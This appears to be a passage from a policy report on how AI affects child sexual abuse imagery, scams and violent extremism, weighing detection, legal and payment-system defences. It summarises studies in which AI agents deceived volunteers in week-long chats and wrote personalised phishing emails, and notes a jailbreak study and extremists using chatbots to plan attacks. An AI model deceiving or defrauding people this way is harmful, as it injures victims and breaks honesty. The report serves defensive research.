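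So hash matching hasn't become obsolete. The IWF added 317,101 new images and videos to its own list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. AI-made items would make up less than 3 per cent of these, even if every one the IWF found was included. The true share is probably higher, because analysts can count only the AI images they recognise. They used to look for an overly polished style, but this no longer worked in 2025 because many AI images were as grainy and badly lit as real photographs.

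### How well classifiers find new images

A classifier looks for signs of a child and of sexual content, so it can flag a new picture, whether a photograph or AI-made. Independent figures on accuracy are scarce. Possessing the test images is a crime for most researchers, so they can't check a developer's results in the usual way.

The most quoted accuracy figures come from Thorn, an American charity that develops detection software. The European Commission cited them in 2022 when it proposed its permanent rules on scanning. If Thorn's classifier was set so that 99.9 per cent of the files it flagged were abuse material, it would find 80 per cent of the abuse material in the test data.

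The classifier's precision would be far lower on an ordinary platform, where few pictures show abuse. If half the test files showed abuse, the figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the harmless ones. If a platform received 10 million pictures, including 100 new abuse images, the classifier would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 8,000 other pictures, so only about 1 per cent of its flags would be right. If the platform ran it only on accounts already under suspicion, and one picture in a thousand there showed abuse, about half the flags would be right, but it would miss offenders who had not yet aroused suspicion.

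False alarms do more damage here than in most kinds of moderation. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported the following year. Hash matching would not have flagged the photographs, because they were new. Having a person check each flag first doesn't fully solve the problem. A reviewer had looked at the father's pictures, and in the example above, reviewers would have to look through 8,000 innocent people's private photographs to confirm 80 abuse images.

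One expert in the workshops by Kelley and colleagues also worried that defenders would have to rebuild their detectors for AI-made abuse images once abusers moved to a new kind of image model.

### Finding the child who needs help

Rescuing children is a separate task from removing images, and AI makes it harder in a way that the totals don't show. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports to police in 2025, or about one in 400. Hash matching helps its staff find these reports by taking known images out of the queue, which leaves more time for new ones that may show a child who is still being abused. Newly generated images go into the same queue and take up some of that time.

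Investigators study the background of a photograph for clues such as a school badge or an unusual wall socket. An image generator can invent these details, so police may spend days looking for a room that doesn't exist. The British government's factsheet also warns that a growing volume of AI images could affect the identification of real victims.

An AI detector can't safely remove the synthetic images from the queue. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 abuse files are AI-made, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It correctly labels 950 files as AI-made, but it also gives that label to 4,950 photographs of real children. If police set aside every file with that label, most of what they ignored would be real abuse. At best, they can use the result to decide what to look at first.

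Children can be at risk even when the imagery is synthetic. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. A fake picture of a particular child may be the first sign that a relative or neighbour has a sexual interest in that child. Other pictures show people whose abuse ended long ago. A workshop expert described seeing a "new set of images" of a victim who is now an adult.

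Better reports would save investigators time even if detection didn't improve. More than 10 per cent of companies' reports in 2025 didn't include enough information to show where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI division and Elon Musk's company X.AI were among a dozen firms that left this information out of more than half their reports, although NCMEC says that both improved considerably in early 2026. Kelley and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by grouping pictures of the same child and picking out the reports that police can most easily act on.

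### Altered pictures and sextortion

British children can report sexual pictures of themselves to a service called Report Remove, run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think a picture is fake. They did so in 397 reports that year and in 420 in the first six months of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal images. The numbers are small and depend on how many children know about the service.

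For these children, hash matching can work before a picture spreads. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is separate from the American law of the same name, turns a child's picture into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and shares the hash with participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests, covering 273,000 images and videos. But the child needs a copy of the file, and the victim of a classmate's fake may learn of it only after it has spread. When NCMEC asks a company to remove a picture that is already online, removal takes 2.6 days on average.

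In financial sextortion, a blackmailer usually poses as a girl online, persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture, and threatens to show it to his friends unless he pays. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of this in 2025, up from 36,000 in 2024. It knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after becoming victims.

Refusing to send a picture used to protect most boys from blackmail, but AI can remove that protection. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused and the offender made a fake picture instead. Suppose a blackmailer contacts 1,000 boys, 50 send a picture, and 10 of those pay. If he threatens the other 950 with fakes and only 2 per cent pay, that adds 19 paying victims. Boys may find a fake less frightening, but he needs very few to believe it would fool their friends.

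Still, fakes probably aren't the main cause of the increase so far. Boys account for 95 per cent of the British sextortion reports in the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, but girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI-made images the IWF found in 2025. If most blackmailers used AI, more of those images would probably show boys, although images used in private threats may never reach the IWF's analysts.

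The charity wants teenagers' devices to block nude pictures. That could stop a boy from sending a real picture, but it would not stop a blackmailer from making a fake one on another device. Banks and payment services can act in both cases, because the blackmailer has to collect the money. Conversations with victims are getting harder to detect, because offenders now move them to private and encrypted apps more quickly.

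### Acting before anyone uploads an image

Since new images take a lot of work to detect, it makes sense to stop people from making them. One way to start is to remove abuse images from the data used to train AI models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University identified more than a thousand confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Hash matching takes little work here because developers can compare training data with the lists of known files. But cleaning the data for the next model doesn't change models people have already downloaded, and offenders also adapt models after their release.

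Developers can test whether a model will produce abuse images before they release it, but in most countries this is legally difficult because a successful test creates an illegal image. Britain's new law lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to possess abuse-image generators for testing. The IWF welcomes government plans for such testing but points out that the law doesn't require companies to test their models before release or to share the results. A developer that expects bad results can therefore skip the tests.

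App stores and advertisers can keep a tool from people who wouldn't know where else to find it. A store examines an app before publishing it, so one refusal can keep it from many users, much as adding one file to a hash list stops many copies. Advertisements need the same scrutiny. In 2025 IWF analysts found AI companion sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The IWF also found subscription services selling access to AI models of particular children, so payment companies can also intervene.

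Hosting companies can remove the models used to generate this imagery. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models made to imitate 128 named victims of abuse. Removing one such model can prevent many future images, so it is a far better use of an investigator's time than removing a single picture. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved, and the host must know what the file is for, which is harder to tell from a model than from a photograph.

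### Where the law draws the line

Jervis's second condition is whether attack can be told apart from defence, and this is easier with AI-made child sexual abuse images than with almost any other online harm. British law is the clearest example. It bans making, possessing or distributing these images and treats realistic ones as it treats photographs, so a moderator or police officer can act on a picture without working out how someone made it. Since 2026, certain platforms have also had to report such content to the National Crime Agency, as Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* explains.

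The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law from child abuse images to the tools for making them. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything designed for creating such images, including software, electronic information and online services. The maximum sentence is five years. Police, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have defences for their work, and so does a person who received such a tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for long. A hosting company isn't liable if it didn't know what it was storing and removes it promptly on finding out. The offence isn't aimed at developers of ordinary image generators, even if offenders misuse them. It didn't take effect when the Act became law in April 2026, because ministers first had to set a starting date.

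The European Union took almost the opposite route. Its ban on AI systems that generate CSAM is set to start on 2 December 2026 and can cover a general system without adequate safeguards, as Radel-Cormann explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). But in March 2026 the images themselves were not illegal in every member state, and EU legislators were still negotiating a common criminal law on them. Investigators working across borders may therefore find that a file is illegal in only some of the countries involved.

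The US Supreme Court lets governments ban possession of real child sexual abuse images because making them requires abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without a real child. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against those images, but since *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the government generally can't punish people for possessing obscene material in their own homes.

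On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court applied these precedents to AI. The defendant, a Wisconsin man, was accused of making thousands of realistic images of children and sending some to a child under 16. The three judges agreed that the constitution protects possessing AI-made images at home if they don't depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The appeal concerned only the possession charge. The other charges included production, distribution and transfer to a child, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). One judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, as Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports. In another case, a trial court ruled that the constitution doesn't protect possessing or receiving obscene AI-made abuse material, according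 to the Justice Department.

The ruling makes guilt depend partly on whether a picture is real, which is the hardest technical question. A defendant with abuse photographs on his computer can now claim that they are all AI-made, and prosecutors may have to prove otherwise. Old fingerprints can help them do so. If a picture matches one that NCMEC listed in 2012, it can't have come from an image generator, because none could make a realistic photograph then. If the picture is new, prosecutors may have to find the child to prove that it is real.

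## Scams

Most of what a scammer sends would be harmless if an honest person had sent it, which makes scams harder to recognise than child abuse images. But scammers have to make a profit, so defenders can beat them by making any one step of the scam too expensive.

Romance baiting, for example, uses every step. The scammer befriends a stranger online, spends weeks winning their trust, and persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia.

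### First contact

Romance scammers look for victims on dating apps and social media, or text strangers and pretend to have the wrong number. They open their accounts with identities they buy, often for $70 to $100 each. Some gangs have begun using language models to word each opening message differently, which makes it harder for filters to block the messages as copies.

The best evidence on AI-written first messages comes from phishing, tricking people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. One group received individual emails written by an AI tool that had searched the web, another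 received an email written by human experts, and a third received ordinary spam.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular security training. Small open-weight models read the top five search results for an employee's email address, wrote a profile, and composed an email from a plausible sender such as a conference organiser. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

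| Trial | Generic email | Targeted email by a person | Targeted email by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 4% | 24% | 10% |

The tie in the first trial is limited evidence that the AI tool matches experts, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the tool researched each person separately. The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, a 54 per cent click rate is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 73 per cent. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates for the same number of people, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

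In the larger trial, the human researcher clearly beat the AI, although the models were far weaker than today's best. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI targeting nearly tripled the click rate, but the generic emails went mostly to employees with no public information about them. In small control groups of people with public profiles, the generic emails did better, with an average click rate of just under 6 per cent. Among people with public profiles, therefore, AI targeting somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

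The AI's advantage was its low cost. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. If the researcher's time was worth $20 an hour, a human-written email cost $2.33, or nearly $10 per click. A scammer could get over 30 times as many clicks for the same money from the AI's emails, even though they were less persuasive.

Defenders can't rely on an email's wording to catch a scam. The university's spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. Language models may do better. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails without a false alarm, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so it could have missed a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. Czybik and colleagues point out that the invented senders' names would have been a reliable signal, because the campaign reused them.

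Scammers who advertise leave similar traces. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a large platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts when the British banking industry shared intelligence with it in a test.

### What a click is worth

The links in these trials led only to an explanation or a survey, so a click shows that a message overcame the recipient's first suspicions, but not that the recipient would have entered a password, let alone sent money. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 clicked. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

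More replies can hurt a scammer, because most people who reply will never pay and talking to them takes time. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that absurd emails about Nigerian fortunes made business sense because only the most gullible people answered them.

Better phishing emails are worth most to scammers who can also automate the conversation that follows. In a hypothetical example, a crude email brings 50 replies and five payments of $500, while a convincing one brings 500 replies and eight payments of the same size. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the scammer makes $1,500 from the crude email and loses $6,000 on the convincing one. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 50 cents, the scammer makes $2,475 from the crude email and $3,750 from the convincing one.

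### Weeks of conversation

Romance scammers spend most of their labour on conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff in one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar worked on finding victims and building trust. These workers followed scripts and, once a victim trusted them, handed the conversation to senior staff, who took the money.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their scam operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, adjust the tone of messages and draft replies. None described using AI for the whole trust-building stage. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. That could change as models get cheaper or as police raid more compounds.

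To test whether AI could do a scammer's job, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were human. The agent's software added typing delays and small mistakes, and sent a friendly message if the conversation went quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one of them called "a very good listener".

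This is good evidence that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week without the other person realising it is an AI, but weaker evidence that AI outperforms real scammers, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training and the two partners recommended different apps. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

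Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting chats and ran three companies' moderation filters on them. None of the filters correctly recognised any of the chats, whose friendly messages contained almost nothing for them to detect. Meta's Llama Guard 3, by contrast, caught 98 per cent of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 per cent of the romance chats, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment.

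A better filter would look at the whole conversation for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. But scammers encourage promising victims to move early to encrypted apps, where the company can't read the messages.

### Cloned voices

A scammer who imitates somebody the victim already trusts can skip the weeks of conversation otherwise needed to build trust. Voice cloning software can imitate a person from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought they were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Another 300 people, who judged single clips, recognised 61 per cent of the clones as AI but also mistook a third of the real voices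 for AI.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) repeated the first task with 1,290 listeners, newer software and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person 59 per cent of the time, and a second genuine recording only 69 per cent of the time. The clone figure is lower than in the first study, but the two studies used different speakers and clips, so this doesn't mean that clones have got worse. In most of the second study's judgments, the listener couldn't identify the speaker. A mother knows her son's voice, but she may listen less carefully if he seems to be crying on a bad line.

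People also struggle to tell AI voices from human ones when they hear a scam script. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of fake bank, tax and prize calls, half of them in generic AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. They treated pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the script for both kinds of voice.

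Asking a question or calling back is a better defence against a cloned voice than listening carefully. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom already phoned relatives to check suspicious stories. When a caller claimed to be a grandson, one participant asked which of three grandsons he was. These checks take a minute and work however good the clone is, but people have to be suspicious enough to make them.

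### Warnings and time-wasting bots

Warnings can make people less likely to fall for AI scam calls, but many still do. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) had an AI system phone 240 people recruited online and try to extract sensitive information. Among participants told nothing about the risks, 77 per cent disclosed it, compared with 33 per cent of those given the strongest warning. A real campaign may achieve less, because people probably have a warning from an experiment fresher in mind than a bank's leaflet.

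Phones can warn people while a scam is happening. Some Android phones now check calls and messages for signs of a scam on the device. This works even with end-to-end encryption if the software can see the decrypted message. Google has also tested a warning that appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. The company said in 2025 that Android blocked more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that figure doesn't measure how much money this saved people.

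Defenders can also waste scammers' time. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI system that poses as a chatty grandmother, and said it had kept some callers on the line for 40 minutes. A few such calls cost a gang very little, but if half of all seemingly interested targets were bots that scammers couldn't distinguish from people, scammers would spend twice as much for each conversation with a real person. The tactic works best while scammers employ people. Once both sides use AI, a wasted conversation costs each of them a few cents, and the defender loses most of the advantage.

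### The payment

Banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses a stolen card or password, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines APP fraud as fraud in which the fraudster tricks someone into sending the money. The customer logs in from their usual phone, passes every security check and confirms the payment.

Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence matters in scams, as British figures show. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance, and that losses from it fell by 5 per cent. But Seers reports for Reuters that losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves, rose by 19 per cent to £576.4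 million.

APP fraud is also rare compared with ordinary payments. Faster Payments, the system for instant transfers between British banks, handles about 5 billion payments a year. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted 301,500 eligible claims over 18 months, or roughly one for every 25,000 payments if each claim involved a single payment. A check that caught half the scams and interrupted one in 1,000 legitimate payments would interrupt 50 legitimate payments for every scam it caught. If each interruption cost the bank £5 in staff time, catching one scam would cost about £250.

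To do better, a bank needs information that isn't in the payment itself. British phone networks now send banks real-time signals that can help show when a customer may be on the phone to a scammer while paying. Branch staff can also notice things that software can't. In April 2025 a bank employee called the police about two vulnerable customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and come back for another £15,000. The police arrested two people who were waiting outside in a van. The call was part of a scheme that lets branch staff contact the police directly. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8 million in 2025 from about 12,000 calls, or nearly £5,000 a call.

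Since late 2024, British banks have also been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer than before. A delay should work well against a fake emergency, because it gives the victim time to phone the relative supposedly in trouble. It is less likely to help someone who has trusted a fake online partner for two months. Romance scammers also let victims withdraw small "profits" first, so the bank may mistake a later £20,000 transfer for an ordinary investor's deposit into an account that has already paid out.

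### Getting the money out

The scammer still has to move the money before a bank freezes it, often through a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their bank account. AI gives scammers some help with opening accounts. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection software and wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, describe criminals using deepfakes to pass identity checks. But scammers still need an account that stays open long enough to use.

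This step is therefore a good place to raise a gang's costs. If a gang pays £500 for a mule account and moves £10,000 through it before the bank closes it, the gang has spent 5 per cent of the proceeds on the account. If the bank closes it after £1,000, the gang has spent half. Banks can look for accounts that send money on as soon as it arrives, as well as for the large payments from strangers described earlier. Banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance.

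Cryptocurrency helps scammers get around these checks. A bank can question a customer's first transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it has little control over the money after that. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that police catch fewer than one in 2,000 of the people behind these scams.

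### How much of the rise comes from AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to FBI figures in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, about 60 per cent more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, counted $12.5 billion of fraud losses in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023, although the number of reports had hardly changed.

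For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4 per cent of all losses. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, so even if all the AI-related losses would not have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

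The true share could be much higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its count may be too low, and victims usually can't tell whether a chatbot translated the messages they received. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company. The figures also can't show how much AI added to losses, because nobody knows how many of the same victims scammers would have reached without it.

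In Britain, losses from impersonation, fake invoices and fake messages from chief executives fell to record lows in 2025, which UK Finance credits to better prevention and public awareness. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs, with investment losses up 40 per cent. This pattern suggests that cloned voices and flawless business emails were not driving the increase, because one would then expect the largest rises in scams that impersonate banks, police officers or company directors. AI could still have contributed to the record highs by helping scammers hold longer conversations with more people.

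Scam attempts seem to have grown much faster than successful scams. BioCatch recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while the number of successful APP frauds rose by 7 per cent, to over 280,000, according to Computer Weekly. BioCatch benefits from alarming figures, and better detection would also increase its count of attempts. But if the two numbers are roughly comparable, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third even though the number of victims rose. This resembles the "acceleration" that scam experts described to Kelley and colleagues.

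### Who repays the victim

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. Reimbursement was previously voluntary. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers, who would otherwise cost it very little.

The rule gives the victim's bank a financial reason to run the check in the earlier example. In the first 18 months, banks repaid £316 million, or 88 per cent of eligible losses. That averages about £1,050 per claim, or £525 for each bank. Spending £250 to catch a scam therefore saves the victim's bank money, whereas without the rule it would save only the customer's money.

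The incentive appears to have worked. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), an independent evaluation found that APP losses through Faster Payments fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. This is consistent with the 19 per cent rise in all APP losses, because the rule doesn't cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank, where losses increased sharply according to Which?, a British consumer group. Scammers may have steered victims towards these unprotected routes. Across all transfers, victims got back only 61 per cent of what they lost.

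Opponents of mandatory reimbursement worry that people will be careless if they expect their bank to pay. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who took too little care, but they rejected only 3 per cent of claims for this reason. That may mean few customers were careless, or that carelessness is hard to prove. Losses from payments covered by the rule still fell, so better checks probably prevented more losses than any added carelessness caused.

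Britain is the only country that requires banks to reimburse victims of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, according to Seers. American banks generally have to refund transfers made by a thief but not those a customer was deceived into making, so they are liable for less as scammers get better at persuading customers to send the money themselves.

### Who earns from the adverts

UK Finance, which represents banks, reports that two-thirds of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud begins online and another 17 per cent through phone networks. Yet banks are the only companies that have to repay the victims, and UK Finance wants technology companies to share the cost. That would benefit its members, but the argument is reasonable because platforms bear little of the loss and also earn money from scam adverts.

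In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent chance that they were committing fraud, and it charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters below that threshold. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included too much. It also said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

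Charging suspected scam advertisers more raises their costs and could make some scams unprofitable. But the platform keeps the extra money, so it can earn more from an advertiser it suspects than from one it trusts.

Some governments are trying to change these incentives. Under rules that EU negotiators agreed in November 2025, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it has to compensate banks that repaid the victims. An Australian law from the same year allows large fines for banks, phone companies and platforms that do too little to prevent scams.

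Liability could considerably change a platform's decisions. Suppose an advertiser brings in $1,000, but the platform would have to pay victims $5,000 if the adverts turned out to be a scam. On average, the platform would lose money on any advertiser more than 20 per cent likely to be a scammer, a far lower threshold than 95 per cent. But nearly four out of five advertisers just above the 20 per cent threshold would be honest, so the platform would do better to check who they are before turning them away.

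## Violent extremism

Violent extremists commit, encourage or glorify violence for an ideological cause. Unlike scammers, they mostly want followers rather than money, and they may need very few. In 2019, one man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A defence that stops 99.98 per cent of attempts would ruin most scammers, but an extremist attempt that gets through may still recruit someone who goes on to kill. Supporters also make propaganda unpaid, so a small increase in the cost of each post won't stop them.

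The law helps defenders less against violent extremism than against child abuse images. In the United States, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) bars the government from punishing people for advocating violence unless they mean to provoke imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Many other countries ban more. But extremists everywhere also post borderline content, which serves a harmful purpose without clearly breaking a law or a platform's rules.

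### From a funny video to a closed group

Recruitment often starts with an entertaining post on a large platform. A link in the post or profile leads to a smaller site or a channel on a messaging app. From there, organisers invite promising people into closed groups, where they can ask for money, train recruits and plan attacks. Some attackers skip steps or never join a group. Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026) describes propaganda as "embedded" in every stage of terrorist groups' work, and reports that these groups increasingly target children, including on gaming platforms.

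One expert told Kelley and colleagues about accounts that used AI-made anime to spread fairly typical propaganda and got far more likes than similar accounts had before. Another described clips of cloned celebrity voices reading extremist material. Such clips reach communities that would never have looked for it.

Suppose a set of extremist videos reaches a million people. One viewer in 1,000 follows a link in them, one in 20 of those visitors joins a closed group, and one member in 50 starts planning an attack. That makes 1,000 visitors, 50 members and one attacker. If AI helps the videos reach ten million people, there could be up to ten attackers, though probably fewer, because the extra viewers are likely to be less interested.

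These invented figures also show why defenders do better late in the chain. A test that flags one innocent person in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the million viewers to find one attacker. Among the 50 members, even a test that flags one innocent person in ten would wrongly flag only about five. But the members are often in encrypted groups that the platform can't read.

The link in the middle is a good target for blocking, because hundreds of different videos may lead to the same channel. Companies would have to tell each other which links to block, and the industry's counter-terrorism forum planned to discuss in 2026 how to do that.

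### Propaganda that researchers have counted

*Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, gives the most detailed recent count. Over six months, ISD found 150 AI-made jihadist videos on TikTok, posted by 71 accounts and viewed more than 5.4 million times, or about 36,000 times per video. Most copied ordinary trends. Zahran Hashim, who organised the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, appears in them as a DJ, a pianist and a football fan. One user remade an Islamic State execution film with characters from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

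The people who made these videos included supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, fans of mass killers, and trolls who mainly wanted attention. They also shared each other's videos. TikTok can remove a video that praises a terrorist without knowing which kind of user made it, but police need to tell these users apart to work out who is dangerous.

The count is a minimum because the researchers found the videos through keywords and TikTok's recommendations. It also can't show whether AI has increased the total audience for jihadist propaganda. On 2 September 2026, 42 of the accounts were still active, and by 8 September none remained on TikTok. Simple searches had turned up much of the material, so the delay in removing the accounts probably had more to do with too little searching than with difficulty recognising the material.

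Borderline videos can reach many more people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) investigated AI-made TikTok videos about migrants coming to Britain, some of which called the migrants "invaders". The most popular had nearly 4 million views, almost three-quarters as many as the 150 jihadist videos combined. TikTok banned several of the accounts and said it removes 99 per cent of violating content before any user reports it. That figure can only cover posts that TikTok has judged to break its rules, so it excludes borderline posts that stay up.

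Some of the accounts operate openly. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes a far-right German Instagram account with 24,000 followers that posts pictures, presumably AI-made, of proud blond families and threatening migrants. A conspiracy account with over 410,000 followers posts diagrams explaining how aircraft supposedly poison the population. Moderators would struggle to find a rule that the family pictures break.

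Extremists also design their pictures to get past moderation software. According to VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), jihadists mostly avoid gore and use lions, horses and masked fighters instead. Some have used AI interior-design tools to make pictures of luxurious rooms with propaganda showing on a television. Far-right users make pictures of the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle and add the number of people he killed.

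### Uses that nobody has counted

Other uses are well documented, but nobody knows how common they are. Islamic State supporters began making video bulletins with AI-generated news presenters in 2024. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* reports that they have since used AI to recreate dead leaders on video. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, lists translation among extremists' uses of AI, but thinks cybercriminals are responsible for the most sophisticated abuse. The social network Gab launched chatbots in 2024 that were instructed to deny the Holocaust.

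Extremists' use of AI for fundraising is still mostly a fear. In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) argues that language models could tailor appeals for money to each donor's culture and help hide where the proceeds go. This is plausible, since scammers already use AI to write to strangers, but the argument doesn't show how much money extremists have raised this way. Similarly, experts told Kelley and colleagues that recruitment bots exist, but not how many people the bots had recruited.

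Extremists seem keen to learn to use AI. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that analysts have watched them trade prompts on Telegram and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. One of the analysts, Emily Klein, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI causing more people to become terrorists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI's effect to be gradual, making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier but also strengthening counter-terrorism tools.

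### Help with planning attacks

The evidence on planning has grown quickly. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Many of these attackers might have gone ahead without AI, so the count doesn't show that AI caused those deaths.

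Armed groups also use generative AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI before, during and after operations, for example to identify captured military equipment. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports another case, in which a faction wanted to know how to cross defensive trenches. Most earlier evidence came from extremists' online posts, which would not have revealed these uses.

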